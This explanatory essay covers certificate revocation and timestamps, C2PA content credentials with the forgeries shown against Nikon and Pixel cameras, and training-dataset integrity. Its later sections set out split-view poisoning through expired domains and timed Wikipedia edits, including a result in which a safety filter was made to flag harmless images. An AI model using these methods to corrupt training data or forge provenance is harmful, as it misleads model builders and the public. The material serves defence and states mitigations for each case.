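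The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) adopted a plan to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days. Apple proposed the plan, 25 CAs and all four browser makers that voted supported it, and five CAs abstained. The ballot argues that a certificate records what was true when the CA issued it and becomes less reliable with time. For example, a domain may have a new owner while the old owner still holds a valid certificate for it. CAs will therefore also have to recheck who controls a domain more often, eventually every 10 days instead of every 398.

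DigiCert gives the dates for the industry limits, and Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) gives that CA's own schedule, which runs ahead of them:

| From | Longest lifetime allowed | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| During 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
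| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

As of October 2026, the 200-day limit is in force and the later steps have not yet taken effect. Let's Encrypt announced the 64-day step on 7 October. It also offers 160-hour certificates, which last just under a week and became generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" and presents these certificates as a way to depend on it less. However, site owners must opt in, and Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default.

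The rules no longer require a CA to revoke very short-lived certificates. The exemption first covered lifetimes of up to ten days, and since March 2026 it has covered lifetimes of up to seven. *SC-63*, a background document for the 2023 vote, explains that ten days was already the longest that a revocation list or an OCSP response could remain valid. A thief who stole the key to a ten-day certificate therefore had no more time to use it than one who stole the key to a revoked certificate and replayed an old "good" response.

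Shorter lifetimes mean that sites have to renew constantly. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a CyberArk survey in which 72% of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, before the limits began to fall. CyberArk sells certificate-management software, so it has an interest in the problem, but more frequent renewals will clearly give owners who renew by hand more chances to forget. Very short lifetimes also bring back some of OCSP's dependence on the CA, since a CA breakdown lasting several days could leave sites without a valid certificate. If a site's key has been stolen, renewal shuts out the thief only if the owner also generates a new key, because the stolen key works with any certificate issued for it.

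### Checking a signature years later

A browser checks that a certificate is valid at the start of a connection and does not need the result after the connection ends. A medicines agency's guideline, however, may be signed in 2026 and checked in 2031 by a developer assembling a training set, after the certificate has expired. If the developer required the certificate to be valid at the time of checking, as a browser does, every genuine document would fail once its signer's certificate expired. The developer instead needs to know whether the certificate was valid, and the key under the agency's control, when the agency signed.

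The CA/Browser Forum's schedule of 200, 100 and 47 days applies only to website server certificates, which are not meant for signing documents. Other kinds of certificate exist for that. The web's rules still show how easily evidence of a revocation can disappear. A CA must keep a revoked certificate on its revocation list until the certificate expires, and may then remove it. This doesn't affect browsers, because a connection made after expiry would fail anyway. But someone checking an old document could find no entry on the CA's latest list and wrongly conclude that the CA had never revoked the certificate.

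To keep its signatures useful, an archive has to save the certificates and revocation lists along with the document. It also has to keep collecting lists for a while afterwards, because a list saved on the day of signing cannot reflect a key theft that nobody has discovered yet.

### A key stolen on 1 March

Suppose the agency has a signing certificate that is valid from 1 January to 31 December. On 1 March a thief copies the private key. The agency still has its own copy and notices nothing, so for three months both can produce valid signatures. The agency finds out on 1 June, and the CA revokes the certificate with effect from 1 March.

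Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons*, a guide to its policy for website certificates, supports this kind of backdating. If a CA learns that a key was compromised before the date on its revocation list, it should move the date back. Mozilla does not endorse backdating for any other reason. If the agency is only replacing a certificate or changing its name, earlier signatures remain as trustworthy as before.

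A hospital holds two guidelines signed with the agency's key, one dated 10 February and the other 5 April. Before 1 June both pass every check. After that, the outcome depends on whether each signature also has a trusted timestamp:

| Date on the guideline | With a matching trusted timestamp | Without a trusted timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Accept. The signature existed 19 days before the theft. | Do not accept on the signature alone. The thief could have signed it in May and written 10 February on it. |
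| 5 April | Reject. Both the agency and the thief could have signed it that day. | Reject. Even if the date is honest, it falls after the theft. |

The timestamp lets the hospital keep trusting the signature on the February guideline but not the one on the April guideline, because it shows when somebody signed but not who signed. The April guideline may well be genuine, since the agency was issuing documents as usual that spring. The agency can compare the hospital's copy with its own records and sign the text again with a new key. Until it does, the signature gives the hospital no reason to believe the guideline is genuine. If the February guideline has no timestamp, the hospital may be able to use other evidence of its age, such as an entry in a public log or a digest it recorded when it downloaded the file in February.

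For this to work, the timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the text. Otherwise a thief could write a false guideline in February, get the unsigned text timestamped, and sign it after stealing the key in March. The timestamp service also has a key that someone might steal and a certificate that will expire. An archive can deal with expiry by getting a new timestamp over the whole package while the old one is still valid.

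The result also depends on the date of 1 March, which came from an investigation and may be wrong. If the thief had been in the system since January, the February guideline could be a forgery with a valid timestamp. To be safe, the agency might ask the CA to use the last date on which the key was certainly secure, but this would cast doubt on more of the agency's genuine documents. If an intruder has tampered with the logs, as at DigiNotar, investigators may be unable to establish that date.

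Short certificate lifetimes don't make all this unnecessary. Suppose the agency uses a new key and a new 160-hour certificate every few days, and the certificate in use on 1 March runs from midnight at the start of 27 February until the afternoon of 5 March. After that, the thief can't use the stolen key to impersonate a website, but can still sign documents with it. On 5 April the thief can sign a false guideline and date it 2 March. A verifier that checks the stated date against the certificate will find that it falls within the certificate's lifetime. Expiry protects browsers because they use their own clocks, whereas this verifier uses a date that the thief chose.

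Short lifetimes are much more useful with timestamps. The thief cannot backdate a timestamp, so a verifier that requires one will reject anything signed with the stolen key after 5 March, even if the agency never discovers the theft. The February guideline is also safe because the agency signed it with a different key. Using short lifetimes and timestamps together reduces the period in doubt from three months to less than five days.

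Signatures from those few days remain a problem, and the verifier may never learn of it. When the agency discovers the theft in June, the certificate expired nearly three months ago. Under rules like those for the web, the CA would not have had to revoke such a short-lived certificate even while it was valid, so the certificate may never appear on a revocation list. The agency would have to warn people in some other way.

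### Withdrawing a key, a statement or a CA

Revoking a certificate because of a stolen key affects everything signed with that key after the effective date. If the owner used the same key in several certificates, all of them must be revoked. Mozilla's guide describes how someone could abuse this. Eve copies the public key from a certificate request that Alice left on a public website. She then gets a certificate for her own domain containing Alice's public key, which is possible because CAs do not always make applicants prove that they hold the private key. Eve reports the key as compromised. If the CA revoked every certificate with that key, it would take Alice's site down. Mozilla therefore requires a CA to revoke other people's certificates only when the person reporting the compromise has shown possession of the private key, or the CA has other verifiable evidence.

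The reason for a revocation matters more for documents than for websites. A browser can refuse every revoked certificate, whatever the reason, but the hospital needs to know whether the agency simply replaced the certificate or the key was stolen, because a theft puts some past signatures in doubt. With website certificates, it often couldn't tell, because CAs omit the reason about half the time. Even when the reason and date are correct, the owner of a file without a timestamp may be unable to prove that it was signed before the key was compromised. This problem is relevant to the camera maker Nikon's revocation of the certificates behind its signed photographs.

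Often the agency only wants to withdraw one guideline because the maximum dose has changed, and its key is still sound. Revoking its certificate from the current date would leave the old guideline's signature valid, since the agency signed it while the key was sound. Backdating the revocation would discredit all the agency's other guidelines as well. A web revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, so it can't list "edition 3 of the dosage guideline". The agency instead has to sign a second statement saying that edition 3 no longer applies, and hospitals need a way to find it.

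The agency could deliver that statement in much the same ways as for certificates. It could publish a list of withdrawn guidelines, which each hospital would have to keep up to date. It could answer queries about individual documents, but would then learn which hospital was consulting which guideline. Or it could make each statement short-lived, by signing "edition 3 is in force until Friday" and renewing it every week. I expect short-lived statements to suit a retrieval index best, because a hospital that loses contact with the agency would stop using old guidelines instead of unknowingly continuing with them. They don't help with a model that has already learned from edition 3.

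Withdrawing trust in a whole CA has the widest effect, because it affects every key the CA has vouched for. If the CA is an intermediate, the CA above it can revoke its certificate, and must do so within seven days if the intermediate's key is compromised. For a root, the makers of browsers and other software have to change their trust lists. Chrome's cut-off for Entrust, which was based on log timestamps, follows the same reasoning that keeps the February guideline trusted. It was reasonable because nobody had stolen Entrust's keys. After a break-in like DigiNotar's, the cut-off date would have to be earlier than the break-in.

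Deleting the CA from the list removes information needed to check old documents. A developer checking in 2031 whether the agency signed a guideline in 2026 needs to know which CAs deserved trust in 2026, including any that have since closed or been removed for later misconduct. A trust list for signed data should keep its former members, along with the dates between which their certificates were trusted and the reason each one left.

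## Signed photographs, video and documents

Some cameras, phones and editing programs now sign the pictures they produce. The main standard for this is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It uses signatures, certificates and timestamps, as web security does, but for files that people crop, compress, repost and keep for years.

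Platforms already use credentials to label AI-generated media. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items using credentials, watermarks and creators' own labels, so the number that came from credentials is unknown.

### What the camera signs

Suppose the medicines agency wants pharmacists to recognise counterfeit tablets, and its photographer takes a picture of a genuine one. Version 2.2 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, outlines what a supporting camera does:

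1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the model of the camera.
2. It hashes the image and adds the digest as another assertion. This is called a hard binding, because it ties the statements to these exact bytes.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file.

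The hash cannot cover the whole file, because the manifest goes into the file after the camera has computed the hash. The camera therefore leaves out a set of bytes called the exclusion range, *E*:

$$
h = H(\text{all bytes of the file outside } E)
$$

Camera makers may put other metadata in *E* too, such as the location. Anyone can then change that metadata without breaking the signature.

### From the camera to an AI company's filter

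The agency's designer crops the photograph and adds the caption "10 mg". The camera's hash no longer matches the file, so the editing program writes a new manifest. The program names the original photograph as an "ingredient", keeps the camera's manifest, lists the edits, hashes the new image and signs the result. If the designer later combines the picture with a second one, the next manifest will have two ingredients.

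After a photograph is edited, a recipient can still check the camera's signature, but only the newest manifest contains a hash that matches the file. The recipient has to trust the editing program's statement that it started from that photograph and only cropped and captioned it. This is weaker than a chain of web certificates, in which each certificate authority (CA) authorises the next key, because each editing program describes its own work. If the camera's manifest includes a thumbnail, a person can at least compare it with the edited picture.

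Suppose a company is collecting pictures to train a model that identifies tablets. For each picture, its intake filter finds the newest manifest and checks the signature, the timestamp, any revocation information, the assertions and the ingredients. It also hashes the image and compares the digest with the one in the manifest. The filter has to do this before the company resizes the picture for training, because resizing changes the bytes.

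Often the manifest can't be checked because the website has removed it. Many sites pass their images through a service that shrinks them for faster loading. Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials* explains that Cloudflare's service discards credentials unless the site's owner turns on a setting. With the setting on, the service keeps them and adds a signed record of its own changes. A competing service also strips embedded metadata by default, according to Fastly's *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum*. The agency could therefore sign every photograph and publish none of the signatures, without anyone having decided to remove them.

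A soft binding is meant to survive this. It can be an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels that encodes an identifier, or a fingerprint, which is a short description computed from the picture's visible content. The filter reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint, then uses it to look up the missing manifest in an online repository. The recovered manifest has a valid signature, but its hash doesn't match the compressed copy. Only the soft binding now links the two, and a fingerprint matches near-duplicates by design. If a counterfeiter changed "10 mg" to "100 mg" in the caption, the altered picture might well lead the filter to the genuine manifest.

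Microsoft helped found C2PA, which makes its own researchers' caution about these methods more persuasive. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) look for combinations of methods that allow "high-confidence validation", which means verifying claims about a file's origin and edits with certainty under defined conditions. They accept a manifest created in a high-security environment, including one recovered through a watermark. They reject fingerprints for this purpose but consider them useful to human investigators.

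Documents are harder than images. The specification covers PDFs, and version 2.3 added plain text files. But a language model normally receives text that other software has extracted from the PDF, and the signature doesn't cover that text. If the extraction software drops a decimal point from the dosage guideline, the PDF's credential remains valid. The hospital can check the PDF when it arrives, but it has to keep its own record of which passages came from it.

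### Whose signatures count

Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest, so a validator, the program that checks credentials, needs a trust list, just as a browser needs a root store. C2PA maintains one list of certificate authorities (CAs) that issue signing certificates and a separate list of CAs that certify timestamp services. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, says on its *Trust lists* page that approved validators must consult the signing-certificate list.

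The CAs on the signers' list issue certificates to products. Version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, stopped treating people and organisations as signers, so a certificate may belong to a camera or an editing program but not to the medicines agency. A web certificate names the agency's domain, but the standard credential on the tablet photograph identifies the signing software, which anybody could have used. Validators may add their own trust lists, so a hospital could choose to recognise a key that the agency has announced, but it would have to arrange this itself.

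To get a certificate, a product has to join C2PA's conformance programme, which approves camera and software products, validators and CAs against published requirements. Before the programme started, validators relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Certificates on the interim list remain usable until they expire, and pictures signed with them before then still count as valid under the older rules. A validator may consult both the interim list and the new one if it tells users which it relied on. In February 2026 C2PA's public Verify site still used only the interim list, so it could show an unknown signer for a picture from a newly approved camera that passed validation elsewhere.

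The current specification is version 2.4, from April 2026. Like earlier versions, it distinguishes valid manifests, which have a correct signature and hashes, from trusted ones, which also have a signer's certificate that leads back to a trust list. A filter that checks only for "valid" would accept a manifest that a forger signed with a certificate they made themselves.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon introduced signing for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode could combine a new exposure with an image file already on the memory card, and the camera signed the result without checking where that file came from. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon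 Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

Nobody had stolen a key or broken any cryptography. Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost their proof too. A trusted timestamp would not have preserved that proof, because the flaw had existed since the launch and no signatures predated it.

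The revocation also had little effect on what people saw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the common validation tools could check for revocation but did not by default. With the check switched on, Horshack's forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default. Some cameras could also still sign images, since Nikon could remove a certificate only when the camera next connected to its cloud service, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* confirms.

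Nikon said it would announce the service's return on its website, but as of October 2026 it is unclear whether the service has resumed. The forged picture still passed at least one approved validator in 2026, months after the revocation.

### A formal analysis of the standard

That last finding comes from Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a preprint by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a forensics company and the US National Security Agency. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also carried out what they describe as the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. Researchers doing this kind of analysis model the protocol and the attacker's powers mathematically, then search for every way a run could end, including with the two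 sides disagreeing about what happened. A later summary extends the conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the specification.

The formal model revealed a problem with timestamps. The camera signs the claim, and a timestamp service then signs the camera's signature together with the time, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp with another, and validators will display the new date without a warning. If the validator accepts only honest timestamp services, a thief who stole a key in March can't get a backdated timestamp, but someone could still take a genuine photograph from February and restamp it in April, so that it appears to have been signed after the theft.

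The specification makes revocation checks optional. A validator that makes one may query the CA but may not use a revocation list. C2PA chose queries over lists partly for privacy, although Golaszewski and colleagues point out that lists protect privacy better. The choice is also awkward now that Let's Encrypt has closed its query service and Firefox has moved to compressed lists.

C2PA doesn't require a certificate check at viewing time because, as its security guidance for version 2.0 notes, the signer can fetch the certificate's status when signing and store it in the file. With a trusted timestamp, anyone can later see that the certificate was good on that day. This works if the certificate later expires normally or someone steals the key after signing. It fails for the Z6III because on 1 September 2025 neither Nikon nor its CA yet knew that the camera was signing other people's files.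 The stored status would have been "good", so only a new check at viewing time could have caught the forgery.

Approved validators also contradicted each other. For Horshack's image, Adobe's Inspect tool reported a valid signature, while Verifieddit reported an invalid one. Neither reported that the certificate had been revoked, so Verifieddit reached the right answer for some other reason. Validators can disagree even when they follow the specification, because they may ignore unfamiliar elements from another version and process the rest.

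The exclusion range also caused trouble, because Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photograph's location there so that users can delete it. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. If an AI company used such pictures to teach a model where certain tablets are sold, an attacker could make the tablets appear to be sold in another country without invalidating any signatures.

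Credentials also expired too soon for archival use. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though the file had not changed. Under the specification, a manifest can remain verifiable indefinitely only if it has a trusted timestamp, which is optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, and that version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining concerns. Their summary doesn't list the adopted changes, but the version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) includes some likely candidates. Version 2.3 lets a signing program declare which version of the specification it followed and name the trust list it used to check ingredients. It also clarifies how validators should handle a CA's responses about revocation. The first two changes should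 reduce contradictory results, although declaring the version is optional. Version 2.3 also extended exclusion ranges to another hashing method, which goes against the researchers' advice to protect the whole file.

The Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, writes in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the conformance programme "ensures that implementations of the standard behave consistently and predictably". Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval rested largely on makers' own reports, and that nobody examined the product or its source code. The contradictory verdicts on the pug support the researchers, although the programme was new when they studied it and could add testing later. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

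### Phones that sign what they are told to

The Z6III's fault was in one camera feature, and a firmware update could presumably fix it. A problem with Android phones is more fundamental. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), an independent security researcher reports signing an AI-generated image so that it appeared to be an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. He also uploaded a fake video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera.

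Google's app holds Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in the conformance programme. It keeps the signing key in a separate secure chip. Buchanan took control of the phone's operating system without extracting the key. An attacker with that control can make the chip sign any data, and the chip cannot check whether the data came from the image sensor. Before issuing certificates, Google's servers require evidence that nobody has tampered with the phone, such as confirmation that it started up with the maker's software. But breaking in after startup does not change that evidence.

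In January, Young and colleagues had judged high-confidence results infeasible for ordinary offline cameras and recommended secure hardware inside the device. Buchanan's forgery suggests that protecting the key is not enough, and that the hardware would also have to control the path from the sensor to the signature, including legitimate edits such as adjusting the colours.

Google can repair the software weaknesses that Buchanan used, but he argues that the hardware weaknesses in phones already sold mostly cannot be repaired. He says he told the affected companies at least 90 days before publishing. On the day he published, the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video, apparently because Google had removed it. That left open what Google would do about other forgeries from compromised phones. Google could revoke the certificates of phones it knows to be compromised, but it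 has to find them first, and validators have to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

### Valid signatures on false statements

A forger may not need a flawed camera, because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI produced an image. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an AI model and embedded an invisible 256-bit watermark in each to mark it as synthetic. They then attached one of two manifests. The accurate one named the AI model and gave the source as AI-generated. The misleading one recorded that a fictitious program, PhotoEditor/2.0, had edited the image, and omitted the source. The researchers' own software signed both manifests, and both signatures were valid.

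A validator sees nothing wrong with the misleading manifest, because it checks who signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. A watermark detector finds the AI watermark but never reads the manifest. The researchers propose running both checks and flagging any image whose watermark contradicts its manifest. They counted a watermark as present when at least 75% of the 256 bits matched. If the bits read from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, 128 of them will match on average, with a standard deviation of

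$$
\sqrt{256 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 8
$$

The threshold of 192 matches is eight standard deviations higher, so accidental matches would be extremely rare. The combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

Detecting watermarks would be harder in practice. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, and nobody tried to remove it, though they cite earlier work that removed watermarks or copied them onto other images. An AI company would need detectors for many makers' watermarks, and makers have good reason not to publish them, since attackers could practise on a public detector. The test also used homemade certificates, which are valid but not trusted, so it doesn't show that an approved editing program would sign the same false statement.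 However, someone could strip the AI company's manifest, open the picture in an approved program and save it with a small edit. The new manifest would accurately record the edit but mislead by containing nothing about AI.

People can also use a true statement to discredit a real picture, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, a counterfeiter could run the agency's genuine tablet photograph through an AI tool that changes a few background pixels. The tool would truthfully record that it had used AI. If a platform reduced that record to an "AI" label, the label would encourage viewers to dismiss the agency's warning. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of a picture changed.

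### What an AI company can infer from a credential

If a credential is trusted, matches the file and has passed a fresh revocation check, the company knows which product's key signed the statements and that the bytes outside the exclusion range are unchanged. The company has to judge separately whether the statements are true, based on what the signer would gain by lying. A statement that a picture is AI-generated is fairly good evidence, because few people other than those attempting a reversal attack want to pass off a real photograph as synthetic. A company that wants to keep synthetic images out of its training set can reasonably drop anything with that label. A statement that a camera took the picture deserves less weight, since a forger has every reason to make it. Even when it is true, the camera may have photographed a screen. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* notes that the standard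 does not prove that nothing happened before the first signature.

A credential can be invalid for many innocent reasons. A website may have compressed the picture and left the old manifest in place, the certificate may have expired, or the validator may not support the manifest's version. If the filter treated an invalid credential more harshly than a missing one, careful forgers would delete theirs and the penalty would fall mostly on honest publishers. It makes more sense to treat the picture as though it had no credential and record why validation failed. Revocation is an exception, because it may reveal a fault that affects other pictures from the same source.

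A missing credential is almost uninformative. Google Messages has displayed credentials since September 2026, and Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, notes that users learn nothing about media that arrive without them. Some invented figures show how little an AI company learns. Suppose half the pictures it collects are photographs and half are AI-generated, that 2% of the photographs and 18% of the AI images originally had credentials, and that websites strip half of them. Then 99% of the photographs and 91% of the AI images arrive without one, and the probability that such a picture is a photograph is

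$$
\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.91} \approx 0.52
$$

The missing credential moved the estimate from 50% to 52%. Rejecting every unsigned picture would make matters worse, because it would discard 99% of the genuine photographs, including nearly all those taken before cameras could sign, and nine in ten of the remaining pictures would be AI-generated.

The company should run the checks on its own computers, partly because public verification sites receive the whole file (McCollum, 2026, *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*). It should also keep the original file, the manifest, the result, the date and the version of the trust list. It can't repeat the check on the training copy after it has resized the picture and the certificate has expired, and it will need the signer's certificate details to find the affected pictures if another camera maker has to revoke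 its certificates, as Nikon did. A hospital should keep the same records for its retrieval index and regularly recheck for revocation, because its assistant may show the tablet photograph to a pharmacist years after the hospital accepted it.

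## Hashes and signatures for training datasets

An AI company that needs pictures of tablets may start from a published dataset instead of crawling the web. Many of the largest image datasets contain no images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions, and anyone training on it must download the pictures from the websites that host them. Maintainers distribute lists because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and copying them can raise privacy and copyright problems.

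When a dataset is a list of web addresses, the images at those addresses can change or disappear while the list stays the same. *DataComp* (2023) describes a pool of 12.8 billion image addresses. *LEMoN* (2024) reports that only 9.96 million images could be downloaded in November 2024 from a smaller version with 12.8 million addresses. In a separate examination of mislabeled images, it found that one cause was pictures changing after indexing. In a larger DataComp crawl, described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), 76.1% of the addresses tried by early April 2026 still returned an image. Download software can hide these losses. The program in *Theia* (2026) replaces each dead link with another address from its list until it has exactly 100,000 pictures, so two people who run it a month apart may get different sets of the same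 size.

### Buying expired domains

Suppose a dataset lists the addresses of 500 photographs on a pharmacy's website, with captions such as "genuine 10 mg tablet". The pharmacy closes and its domain name expires. An attacker registers the name and puts a picture of a counterfeit at each of the 500 addresses. The captions are stored in the list, so they stay the same, and anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets counterfeits labelled as genuine.

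*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. Web certificates don't prevent it, since they show who controls a domain now. The researchers got certificates from Let's Encrypt for the expired domains they bought.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a check of every domain in ten image datasets and the price of the expired ones. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed, and the highest share was at least 0.61%, for FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of faces. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a slightly higher range, 0.02% to 0.79%.) For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of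 LAION-400M. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each and logged the requests, returning only "not found" errors. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on their own model by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a local copy of LAION-400M. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a harmless image as indecent more than 90% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

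### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Other datasets do contain the data, but as a snapshot of a site that anyone can edit. English Wikipedia published a snapshot twice a month, and its software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a given article. If *t*<sub>0</sub> is the start of a snapshot and *t*<sub>i</sub> the time at which the software copies article *i*, then

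$$
t_i \approx t_0 + \left(t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}\right)
$$

where "prev" marks the times for the previous snapshot. If the software reached the article on a drug nine hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it about nine hours into the next. The attacker changes 10 mg to 100 mg shortly beforehand. An editor may correct the article an hour later, but the wrong dose stays in the snapshot.

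Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, and that 32% of corrections took longer than that. After accounting for edits made too late or reverted too early, they concluded that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that limits on editing speed and IP address bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

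A hash of the snapshot doesn't help, because the official file itself contains the false dose. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators before release. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. They told Wikipedia about the problem, but in May 2025 the NSA still described the snapshot times as known.

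### Checking each item against a hash

A maintainer can stop split-view poisoning by recording the SHA-256 digest of each image when first collecting it. The user's download program hashes whatever the website returns and discards the image if its digest differs from the recorded one. As with Content Credentials, the program has to check the image before making any changes to it, such as the face blurring that DataComp's download settings apply automatically.

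After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing SHA-256 digests of their images. The researchers also updated img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged, with an option to check the digests. *DataComp* includes a digest field with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". But three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without digests. Digests also help only if users check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, already had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

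A digest can't reveal changes made before it was computed. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so the digests added later were presumably computed from a later download. If an attacker had already replaced an image by then, its digest would match the replacement, not the original.

The check also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same digest. Websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. Enforcing the check would keep 38% of the images still online. An attacker who spent $1,000 on expired domains could have controlled about 0.08% of the dataset, or 2,600 images. The check would remove all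 of them, along with nearly 700 other images for each poisoned one.

Web pages change even more easily. If the medicines agency adds a cookie notice to its guideline page or updates the year in the footer, the digest changes even though the dose is still 10 mg. A maintainer could hash only the main text, but then every user would need software that extracts it in exactly the same way.

The alternative is to archive the data, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does with its images. It can do this because its maintainers understand the images to be in the public domain. Exact hashes work well for files that somebody maintains. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) collected 37 published datasets and compared 5,935 files with the checksums their hosts had published, and all of them matched.

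### Similarity fingerprints

Like the fingerprints that can recover missing Content Credentials, a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses an image. The COYO-700M dataset came with a perceptual hash for each image. Checking these hashes would keep many of the images that an exact check rejects, but an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

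Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype from a security company, measures the similarity of whole datasets. It hashes every item, which gives a set of hashes *A* for one dataset and *B* for the other, and estimates the fraction

$$
J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}
$$

that is, the number of items in both datasets divided by the number in either. It does this with a method called MinHash. In its basic form, the program applies 400 different hash functions to every item in a dataset and keeps only the smallest result from each function. These 400 numbers are the dataset's fingerprint. For any one function, every item in the combined datasets is equally likely to give the smallest result, and the two fingerprints agree if that item is in both. The probability of agreement is therefore *J*, and the share of the 400 numbers that match is an estimate of it. When Trail of Bits compared a standard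 set of handwritten digits with half of itself, the estimate was 52.5% and the true figure 50%.

Such a fingerprint lets a company find out whether its training data overlaps heavily with a dataset known to be bad, without either side handing over the data. It is much worse at detecting a small change. Suppose an attacker replaces 250 documents in a set of one million. Then *J* is 999,750 / 1,000,250, or about 0.9995, and the probability that all 400 numbers stay the same is

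$$
0.9995^{400} \approx 0.82
$$

The poisoned set would have the same fingerprint as the clean one about four times in five. Datasig also doesn't solve the problem of resized pictures, because it hashes each item exactly and counts a recompressed copy as new.

### Signing the whole dataset

A digest on the same server as the data, such as NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2*, reveals a damaged download, but an intruder could replace both. A signature closes this gap unless the intruder also has the private key, and one signature can cover a dataset of any size:

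1. The maintainer hashes each image or document.
2. For each item, the maintainer writes an entry with its address or file name, length, digest and caption. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the images, which left the images unprotected. Hashing only the images would let an attacker swap the captions.
3. The maintainer puts the entries into a canonical form, with fixed rules for their order and encoding, to make a manifest. Otherwise two programs could describe the same dataset in different bytes and get different hashes.
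4. The maintainer combines the hashes of the entries in a Merkle tree, as a Certificate Transparency log does, to get a single root hash.
5. The maintainer signs a short statement containing the dataset's name, version, date and root hash.

Hashing each file separately is safer than hashing one archive of them all. The battery researchers found three records whose host rebuilds the download archive on every request, and a rebuilt archive can have different bytes even if the files inside are the same.

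A Merkle tree is useful because people often download only part of a large dataset. For LAION-400M, a list of every image's digest would take about 13 gigabytes. Someone who wants a few thousand images can instead check each one against the signed root with a proof of 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

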